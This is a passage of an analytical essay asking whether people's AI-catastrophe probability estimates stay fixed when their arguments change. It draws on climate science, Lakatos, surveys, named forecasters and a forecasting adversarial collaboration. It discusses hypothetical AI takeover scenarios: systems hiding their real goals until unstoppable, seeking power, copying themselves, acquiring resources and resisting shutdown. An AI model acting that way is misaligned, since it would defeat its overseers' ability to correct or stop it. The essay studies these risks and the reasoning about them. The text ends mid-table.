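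They estimated a 66% chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, the IPCC adopted roughly the same result in 2021, giving a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a best estimate of 3°C. The table shows how the ranges changed.

| Year | Assessment | Range | Probability attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's committee | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
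| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C | At least 66% |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | At least 66% |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C | At least 66% |

Almost all the narrowing came from raising the low end. Sherwood and colleagues explain that for climate sensitivity to be 1.5°C or less, several unlikely things would have to be true together. For instance, low clouds would have to counteract warming, and air pollution would have to have barely cooled the planet. They also tested how much their answer depended on any one source by leaving out the historical record, the cold periods and the warm periods in turn. The 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.1°C each time. A different starting assumption about which values were plausible raised the upper limit to 4.5°C.

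Sherwood and colleagues give a 93% chance that the true value lies within the old range, and at least an 82% chance under every alternative they considered plausible. They call Charney's estimate "prescient".

Yet the critics were right as well. Van der Sluijs and colleagues had explained why the range stayed the same, without saying that it was wrong, and their explanation did not depend on the evidence continuing to support exactly those numbers. This matters most at the low end, which the IPCC raised to 2°C in 2007 and lowered back to 1.5°C in 2013. Seven years later, Sherwood and colleagues gave less than a 5% chance to anything below 2°C. They relied partly on new evidence that the IPCC could not have used, but also on a better way of combining what scientists already knew.

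The unchanged range also did some good. Lahn describes how its use in policy created demand for more precise estimates of climate sensitivity, which helped bring about the research that eventually changed the range.

Nic Lewis disputes the new figures. In *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), he writes only that the 2020 assessment "claimed" to narrow the range substantially. In a 2022 study, he applied the assessment's basic method to different inputs and found a much lower sensitivity. Sherwood and Forest reply that he used evidence selectively, above all by ruling out the possibility that an uneven pattern of ocean warming has temporarily held temperatures down. Sherwood is defending his own work, but he and Forest cite several newer studies that support this possibility. If Lewis is right, the IPCC's old lower limit was better justified than it now looks.

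Maria and Tom can take some encouragement from this history, because a number can be close to the truth even if people kept it partly out of habit. But climate scientists could check Charney's range against evidence from clouds, thermometers and ice ages, which might have conflicted with it. Sherwood and colleagues write that if every possible value had conflicted with some of the evidence, they would have had to look for mistakes. It is much harder to say what evidence would conflict with the claim that controlling advanced AI "might be hard".

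### When a core is worth protecting

A core that is vague enough to survive any discovery may support only a vague estimate. Someone can believe that AI might be hard to control and put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or at 60%. Ord and Yudkowsky both accept something close to Garfinkel's core, but Ord's estimate is 1 in 10 and Yudkowsky is nearly certain of disaster. Their difference must come from the details, so either of them should be ready to revise his number when an important detail fails. Maria's core justifies saying that the risk is too large to ignore, and Tom's justifies saying that people often muddle through, but neither core is precise enough to settle whether the number should be 20% or 5%, or 1% or 8%.

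General claims can sometimes support exact figures. By the 1950s, doctors had measured how much more often smokers got lung cancer than nonsmokers, long before anyone understood in detail how smoke causes it. Theories about the mechanism could change without affecting the figure. But the doctors got that figure by counting thousands of patients, and nobody has comparable data for AI.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell when protecting a core is productive. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He did not think it irrational to protect the core this way. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to surprising new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

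Newton's theory of gravity provides an example of each. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it should be. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury was straying too, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody confirmed that it existed, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had made the same kind of repair both times, and astronomers could tell which one was good only by looking for the planets.

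Maria's new argument would be progressive if it led her to predict something that people with low estimates do not expect. She could predict, for example, that by 2030 a large company will have tried and failed to take back an important decision from its AI systems. Tom could predict that developers will need less time to correct a serious fault as their models become more capable. If Maria instead describes every new product as another step in the handover, and Tom describes every accident as a lesson learned, both are protecting their cores in the degenerating way.

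In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos had earlier studied how mathematicians repair proofs. His main example is Leonhard Euler's rule that in a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it obeys the rule. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

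One response is to say that a hollow cube was never a proper solid. Lakatos called this "monster-barring", and it saves the rule by changing what "solid" means. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails for hollow solids and add it to the rule as a condition. The rule then covers fewer solids, but mathematicians know exactly which ones it covers.

Maria would be monster-barring if she said that by a "sudden jump" she had always meant rapid progress over twenty years. She would be making the better kind of repair if she said that AI will cause a catastrophe only if companies hand over decisions they cannot take back. But unless she is certain that companies will do this, she should give catastrophe a lower probability than she would without that condition.

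Lakatos set no time limit for a programme to recover. A programme can stagnate for decades and then recover, as Kempe's approach to the four colour theorem did, so he thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating one. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no deadline doesn't rule anything out. Lakatos answered that people who stay with a failing programme must at least admit its failures in public. Maria would then have to write next to her 20% that she had wrongly expected a sudden jump, and Tom next to his 1% that he had misjudged the arrival of dangerous AI by most of a century.

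## Have the estimates really stayed fixed?

The stability test requires someone who dropped an argument but kept the same estimate. There is plenty of evidence that the arguments for worrying about AI have changed. It is much harder to find a named person on record as having done both, and many people who have published an estimate more than once have changed it.

### What replaced the sudden jump

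Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written while he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of the replaced arguments. It starts from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which combined the alignment problem (the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend) with a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and concluded that an existential catastrophe is likely.

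That argument relied on the jump to explain how a single system could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take control. The jump also explained why people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and why a system might hide its real goals until nobody could stop it.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, dropped the jump from the argument but kept the alignment problem. They argued that if companies spread badly aligned AI through the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Other writers worried about dangers that do not depend on the alignment problem. People might misuse AI, AI might raise the risk of war between great powers, or competition might wear away the things people value.

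Adamczewski's summary shows that the conclusion became weaker as the arguments changed. Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the harm they described would be existential, and Adamczewski thought the other dangers rarely would be. This affects how to read Maria's estimate, because she has moved from an argument about a sudden jump to one about a gradual loss of control. If she still means a 20% chance of extinction, her new argument has to support a stronger claim than the people who developed it were making. She may instead mean a 20% chance that human values fade, in which case the same number now describes a different outcome.

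Adamczewski also found it unclear which of the arguments motivated people, and he asked them to say. One commenter answered that their main motivation was that AI will have a large impact and it is worth trying to make that impact good. That reason would still hold if every other argument in the study failed, and it is compatible with almost any estimate.

Another commenter believed that many people who worried about a jump had always thought it less than 50% likely, and perhaps very unlikely. Such a person might lower their estimate of a jump from 15% to 5% without anyone noticing. But if they thought a jump would almost certainly be fatal, their catastrophe estimate should fall by nearly 10 percentage points.

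The study therefore provides half of what the test needs, because it tracks arguments across a field but doesn't record who gave up which argument or whether that person's estimate then changed.

### Three surveys with a median of 5%

Surveys of AI researchers provide numbers but no arguments. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Each time, they asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys.

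The median stayed at 5% while AI changed enormously between 2016 and 2023, but it leaves out too much to show on its own that a whole profession failed the stability test. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. If another 3% of respondents had done so, the median would have been 10%, and people would have said that researchers' fears had doubled since 2016.

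A median can also stay the same when most people change their minds. Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey, and 40 say 1%, 20 say 5% and 40 say 20%. A year later, everyone who said 1% says 20%, and vice versa. The median is still 5% and the mean is still 9.4%, although 80 people have changed their estimates by a factor of 20.

The surveys could not detect this because they mostly reached different people each time. Only 15% to 21% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied. The first two surveys covered authors from two leading conferences, and the third added authors from four other conferences and journals. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2%, so the median may not have stayed fixed.

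The wording also meant that some of the most important news might not change people's answers. Respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, and the question had no deadline. In 2022, researchers thought such machines had an even chance of existing by 2060. By 2023, that date had moved up to 2047. The earlier date should raise a person's estimate of a catastrophe by 2070, but it need not affect their answer to this question.

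Small changes in wording affected the estimates as much as several years of AI progress did. In 2023, some researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the probability that this will happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high.

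Many respondents probably choose a convenient round number. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), Garfinkel imagined a busy person who is asked how likely it is that the death of all the bees will kill everyone, and who answers 10% to get it over with. He also found it strange that researchers could report a substantial chance of disaster from their own field and carry on as before. Some of them may not really believe the number they gave. If so, it could stay the same for years because they never think about it.

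### Who joins, who leaves and who gets counted

People who work on AI risk are an even harder group to track, because their estimates affect whether they belong to it. In the same interview, Garfinkel offered three explanations for the high estimates common in his field. People there may have examined strong arguments that others have ignored. Those who changed careers to work on AI risk may already have found AI frightening. And people who join any community tend to move towards its average view. He thought all three probably mattered but did not know how much each did.

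The second explanation could keep a field's median fixed while everyone in it becomes less worried. Suppose that people work on AI risk only if their estimate is above 10%. Of the 1,000 who do, 500 are above 20% and 250 are above 40%, so the median is 20%. Then an important argument fails, and everyone halves their estimate. The 500 people who were between 10% and 20% drop below 10% and leave. Of the 500 who stay, the 250 who were above 40% are now above 20%. The median is still 20%, but the field has lost half its members, so its size shows the argument's effect better than the median does.

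A field's arguments can also seem to change because the field has come to include more people. A commenter on Adamczewski's study pointed out that there were surely people in 2010 who thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They may have held that view ever since, but others now count them as part of the field. Their argument would then look like a replacement for an older one, even though nobody had changed their mind.

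Insiders disagree about what happened to the estimates. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier many people around him had thought the risk was very high and would probably arrive suddenly. He was confident that average views had since become less gloomy. He thought new evidence could not fully explain the shift, because people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and some had. On this account, the estimates fell as the arguments changed, which is the opposite of the pattern the stability test is meant to detect.

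Another participant, who had worked at the same institute, remembered it differently. They thought most people with a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one, and that younger researchers who agreed with Christiano had changed the mix of views. They said their own view had become more nuanced but their "bottom line" had not changed significantly, as far as they could remember. A critic could cite this as evidence of a fixed conclusion, but the participant gave no numerical estimate and identified no argument they had abandoned.

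The participant had suggested that the newcomers disagreed with Yudkowsky's institute because they came from machine learning. One of them, Rohin Shah, replied that he had started in a different branch of computer science and had moved into machine learning because he already disagreed with the institute's approach. The participant accepted the correction. Garfinkel warned that his memory might be exaggerated and admitted that he was "a bit fuzzy" about his own earlier beliefs. If people this close to the events cannot reconstruct them after three years, an outsider needs written records of what particular people thought.

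### Garfinkel's fall and return

Garfinkel's record is the most useful because he clearly gave up an argument. In the 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, he said he had also become more concerned about some other long-run effects of AI, but not enough to offset the tenfold drop in his estimate of the chance of an existential accident.

In the forum discussion, Garfinkel put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. A reader inferred that he had started at 1% to 10%, and Garfinkel said the numbers sounded reasonable. Nobody seems to have written down the earlier estimate at the time, so the size of the drop depends on his memory. He had recorded the interview about a year before its release.

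By May 2023, his estimate for this century was in the "low to mid single digits". He still gave little weight to the classic arguments. He pointed out, for example, that they involved an AI repeatedly rewriting its own code, whereas modern systems improve mainly through large amounts of computing power and data.

If we represent his three estimates as 5%, 0.5% and 3%, his odds of catastrophe fell by a factor of about 10 and then rose by a factor of about 6. Someone who saw only the first and last estimates would find that his odds had changed by less than a factor of 2, even though he had completely lost faith in the original arguments. They would probably conclude that those arguments had never mattered to him. The 2020 estimate shows that they did. Anyone who compares only two dates can miss changes that offset each other.

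The return still needs an explanation. By 2023, Garfinkel was worried that nobody understood how large AI models reach their decisions, and that training might give them goals nobody intended. He found evidence on both sides in human evolution. Evolution had made most people reluctant to kill, which suggested that training might make AI averse to violence. But it had also produced psychopaths, and people who care about minds in distant galaxies billions of years from now, which nobody would have predicted.

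He also thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that the arguments for catastrophe would prove very strong once someone filled in the gaps. That alone could produce an estimate like his. For example, if strong arguments would justify an estimate of 40% and failed ones 0.5%, his overall estimate should be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 4.5%. So a person can find an argument unconvincing and still get most of their estimate from the chance that it is right.

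A sceptic could reply that by 2023 Garfinkel was running an AI governance organisation and his estimate had moved towards those of his colleagues. His own remarks about communities make this a fair concern. But his estimate was still below the average for his field, and he said his method was too rough to support a precise figure.

### The same argument with a higher number

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, changed his estimate without changing his argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first released in 2021, divides the danger into six steps, and Carlsmith gave each a probability. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He assigned 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to the other four steps, which run from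 the difficulty of aligning such systems to their taking power from humanity for good. The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. A year after releasing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

He later explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His 5% and 65% together implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the relevant AI arrived. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest. He changed his estimate because it did not match what he expected to think later, not because he had found a new argument.

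According to the essay, you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence in something will later double. Suppose you are at 1% but see a 60% chance that you will be at 2% next year. Even if you would otherwise drop to zero, your expected credence next year is 1.2%, so that should be your credence now. A sceptic who says 1% but expects the next few generations of AI to frighten them should therefore raise their estimate now.

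The report also shows why an estimate with a deadline should sometimes change. If Carlsmith had become certain that the relevant AI would be possible by 2070, and nothing else had changed, his 5% should have risen to 7.7%. If people expected dangerous AI much later than now seems likely, and have kept the same estimate for a fixed deadline, they must have become more hopeful about something else, as Tom has.

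In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at the company he was joining, but he gave no new figure. He acknowledged that a salary, shares and a closed circle of colleagues might distort his views, and said he was lucky to have published many of them before joining. If his estimate falls, observers can ask which of the six probabilities changed, something they can do with few other people's estimates.

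### People who never relied on the old arguments

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI safety: Christiano, Rohin Shah, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave. Shah summarised the conversations in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020). All four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought a sudden jump unlikely, but three were working on AI safety anyway.

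Their reasons for the work were different from the traditional arguments, though critics might see them as people who kept the conclusion after the argument failed. Gleave argued that some organisations were trying hard to build human-level AI, that success would transform the world, and that the field was not focused on making its systems safe and reliable. He did not need the traditional arguments to support these claims. He gave a 10% chance that safety was as hard as a caricature of Yudkowsky's institute would suggest, which is different from a 10% chance of catastrophe.

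Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing extra to prevent it. He put it at 70% if AI makes a sudden jump, though he was very unsure of that figure. These numbers imply that he gave a jump at most a 14% chance, since 70% of 14% is about 10%, his whole estimate. If he gave it a 10% chance, the jump would account for 7 of his 10 percentage points, so most of his estimate would depend on something he thought unlikely.

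Shah later went through Carlsmith's six steps and arrived at about 3%, which he then corrected to about 4%. This estimate covers only one route to catastrophe, and only until 2070, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 10%.

Christiano's numbers are just as easy to misread. In 2019, he thought that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then. These figures answer different questions from the 2019 one, so they may not show whether his estimate changed. The first two are about twice the 10%, and the third is more than four times as high. He also warned that he might say 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another, so two matching answers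 would be partly luck.

### Yudkowsky and Amodei

Yudkowsky's estimate has risen, but he has published too few numbers to show by how much. In his early writing, he hoped that a small group might solve the alignment problem and build a safe superintelligence. In April 2022, he wrote a serious post, though tagged April Fools', saying that humanity's chances had become so poor that people should aim to "die with dignity". He proposed measuring progress in the log-odds of survival, and joked about a project that doubles the chance "from 0% to 0%".

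His central argument, that people will not be able to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, has changed much less than his hopes of solving the problem. He is therefore a poor example of someone who replaces arguments to protect an estimate. His record better matches the complaint that he fits every observation into one theory. Because he is now close to certainty, even a large change in his odds would barely change the probability he gives.

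Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes closer to a fixed number. In 2023, he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. In 2025, after his company's models had improved enormously, he said there was a 25% chance that things would go really badly. But 25% was the top of his earlier range, both descriptions of the event are vague, and he did not say that he had dropped or replaced any of his arguments.

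One contributor to the forum thread *How did you update on AI safety in 2023* changed their view of the main danger while their estimate of catastrophe moved only slightly. Their estimate fell from about 30% to about 25%, a reduction in the odds by a factor of 1.3, mainly because governments had begun to take AI seriously. For the next five years, they had also become less worried about misaligned AI and more worried about people misusing it, because language models did not seem to pursue goals of their own by default. But they explained the small fall in their estimate, and the shift from misalignment to misuse applied only to those five years.

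### Sceptics with and without numbers

The same test should apply to people who expect AI to be safe, but many of them have given at most one estimate, and some have given none.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid doing so. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Evolution gave people that desire, they wrote, and engineers have no reason to build it into machines. After ChatGPT's success, LeCun emphasized the weaknesses of language models more, saying they could not plan or understand the physical world as well as a cat. By 2025, he was calling them a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and he left Meta to found a company to build a different kind of AI.

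The argument about language models has become harder to defend as the models have improved. LeCun could drop it and rely on the 2019 argument, which he never gave up. Whether his estimate should then rise depends on how much the weakness of current models contributed to it, which he has not said.

Hanson's reasons have changed more. In the AI Impacts interview, he said that progress in most fields is gradual, that the AI boom of the time looked like earlier ones that had produced little, and that human-level AI was probably centuries away. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he still rejected a sudden takeover by a single system, but he also argued that people should think of advanced AIs as their descendants, whose values will differ from theirs as human descendants' values would. On that view, some futures that Christiano would call a disaster are a normal change of generations.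 Shah's summary gives no catastrophe estimate for Hanson, and any later figure would depend on which of these futures he counted as catastrophes.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, publicly raised his estimate from about 1% to about 3% in July 2025. He did so because he had lost confidence in some of the people in charge of the technology, above all Elon Musk, not because the technology itself had impressed him more. The rise was only two percentage points, but it roughly tripled the odds, a larger proportional change than Carlsmith's.

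Liam Robins, whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, listed the claims behind it in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. They cover whether people can align a superintelligence and whether an unaligned one would spare humanity. Readers can see which of his numbers changed, even if they disagree with them.

### How many cases fit

The table lists the people whose estimates or reasons are on record at more than one date, including Toby Ord, whose balance of good and bad news was discussed earlier.

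| Person | Estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 1–10% (from memory), 0.1–1% (2020), low to mid single digits (2023) | Gave up the classic arguments |
| Carlsmith | 5% (2021), over 10% (2022) | Kept the same six steps |
| Shah | About 10% (2019), about 4% by one route (2021) | Never relied on the classic arguments |
| Christiano | 10% (2019), 20–46% (2023), for different events | Never relied on the classic arguments |
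| Yudkowsky | Rose to near certainty, few figures | Kept his central argument |
| Amodei | 10–25% (2023), 25% (2025) | No recorded replacement |
| Ord | 1 in 10 (2020), no clear change (2024) | Main scenario no longer directly applied |
| Forum contributor | About 30%, then about 25% (2023) | Near-term worry moved to misuse |
| LeCun | Below 0.01%, one figure | Added an argument and kept the old one |
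| Hanson | No figure | Changed his emphasis |
| Marcus | About 1%, then about 3% (2025) | Lost confidence in developers |
| Robins | 3.38%, then 17.42% (2026) | Revised several probabilities |

None of the twelve clearly fits the test's description. Ord comes closest, because he said an important scenario had weakened while his overall estimate showed no clear movement. But he rounds so coarsely that his odds could have changed substantially without changing the number. The forum contributor is the next closest, since their estimate fell slightly and their reasons partly changed. Garfinkel would look like a perfect example without the number he gave when asked in 2020.

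These twelve are not a random sample, so we cannot conclude that the pattern is rare. People who publish a probability and later revisit it probably pay more attention to their reasons than people who repeat a number in conversation. People who have never written down an estimate, or never said which argument theirs depends on, may be the most likely to fail the test. Sceptics are especially hard to check, because someone who thinks the idea is absurd has little reason to work out whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

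## Do the arguments move the estimates?

We know that Garfinkel's estimate fell and rose again only because someone asked him for a number in 2020. Researchers can look for such changes deliberately by recording people's estimates, presenting them with arguments, and recording their estimates again.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

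### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events, and the other two were experts. All had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

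Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise that person's views and then look for questions that might change either person's mind.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

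| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median before and after | 0.10%, 0.12% | 25%, 20% |
| Change in the median's odds | × 1.2 | × 0.75 |
| Mean before and after | 0.54%, 0.46% | 28.4%, 23.8% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 (plus one who corrected a typo) | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The two groups' medians moved by similar amounts in odds, which are the right measure of how someone responds to an argument. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the worried group's fell by a factor of 1.33. In percentage points, however, the worried group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics'.

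The sceptics' median also doesn't show how many of them changed their minds. Nine of the 11 did, compared with six of the 11 worried participants, but the sceptics moved in opposite directions and their changes largely cancelled out. Their mean fell while their median rose.

The two sides still ended far apart. The worried group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. If the medians had met halfway in log odds, both groups would have finished at about 1.8%.

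News seems to have influenced the six worried participants who lowered their estimates at least as much as the sceptics' arguments did. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which cut the odds by a factor of 3.5. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

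By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used, so misunderstanding does not explain why the arguments had so little effect. The worried participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the worried group thought commercial pressure would make companies careless.

This result is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. People who know a subject well have usually heard the other side's arguments before, and an argument they have already taken into account gives them no reason to change their beliefs.

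### Measuring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their catastrophe estimate if it did. The researchers then calculated what the estimate would have to be if it did not.

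Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a person whose estimate is 25%. The person thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If it does not happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% equals 25%.

To score the question, we measure uncertainty at a credence *p* as −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. At 25%, the person's uncertainty is 0.56. It would drop to 0.23 if the event happened and rise to 0.61 if it did not, for an average of 0.53. Learning the answer to the question would therefore remove about 5% of the uncertainty on average, while learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it.

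The best question for a typical worried participant would remove about that 5% of their uncertainty. The best question for a typical sceptic would remove about 10%, but of a much smaller uncertainty. Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating implies that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%. Sceptics are therefore being consistent when they say they do not expect to change their minds much.

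The answers also give some idea of whether people's estimates depend on the arguments they state. Many sceptics argued that killing everyone is hard. The researchers asked them to suppose that in 2030 a panel of top superforecasters is more than 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate would then be 0.75%, about four times what it would be otherwise. Many worried participants argued that nobody knows how to align AI. If experts chosen by their own side agreed that someone had solved this in theory, their median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, cutting the odds by a factor of 16.

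Both groups expected to change their estimates a great deal if a central argument failed, as an honest person should under the stability test. But they were predicting their own reactions, and people are often wrong about what influences them. They also made most of these forecasts in about ten minutes.

Both groups considered it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. Yet if researchers published four demonstrations of this tendency, the median participant in each group would not change their estimate at all. The participants' comments suggest that they doubted such demonstrations would be good evidence, though a critic could say that the argument was only for show. One participant thought the demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who judged them.

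A crux for one person does not necessarily bring two people closer together, so the researchers also compared every sceptic with every worried participant, making 121 pairs. The question that most reduced disagreement was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

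The effect was small for a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake was at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If testers did not, Blake would stay at about 0.20% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Based on both their forecasts, the chance of such a finding was about 22%. On average, then, learning the answer would narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

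Almost all of that convergence would come from Yael worrying less after a quiet few years. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake if testers found the abilities, with their median estimate rising tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that testers would find them.

### Whose change of mind would count

Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much people's beliefs about AI risk come from explicit arguments and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words. They also allow that factors unrelated to evidence may play a part.

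There is some evidence that differing worldviews help explain the disagreement. The sceptics tended to start from the belief that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

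These worldviews can be partly put into words, though, because they lead to different dates. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about speed, and people can check some predictions about speed fairly soon.

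The evidence for other influences is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so they may be more conscientious. Early readers guessed that the worried group might be more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and neither would explain why a particular person kept a particular estimate.

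The most suggestive finding is that, of the questions with answers due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their catastrophe estimates had halved. The median worried participant saw a 20% chance of this and would lower their own estimate to 6% if it happened.

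This could be reasonable. If several people whose judgment you trust suddenly become less afraid, they have probably learned something you would want to know. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than simple conformity. But the median sceptic's estimate would not have changed at all if alignment researchers, who know the subject well, had halved theirs. The worried group gave superforecasters some weight, but much less than it gave its own side. Either each side thought the other had poor judgment, or people valued agreeing with their friends for its own sake. We can't tell which from the forecasts.

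Trust in peers can also keep estimates fixed without anyone being dishonest. Suppose each of ten researchers privately finds that an important argument has failed, but will lower their estimate only after three of the others do. Nobody moves first, so all ten estimates stay the same. An outsider would think the researchers were ignoring the failed argument, when each was deferring to sensible colleagues who still seemed worried.

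At least one of the five researchers has since sounded more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano did not say how much his estimate had changed, but it does not sound as if he has halved it. By the worried group's forecasts, its median should rise to about 32% if fewer than three of the five have halved their estimates by 2030.

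### Forecasters who expected slower progress

The 11 sceptics came from an earlier, larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, and rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

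The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters (42% compared with 9%) to have attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

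| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
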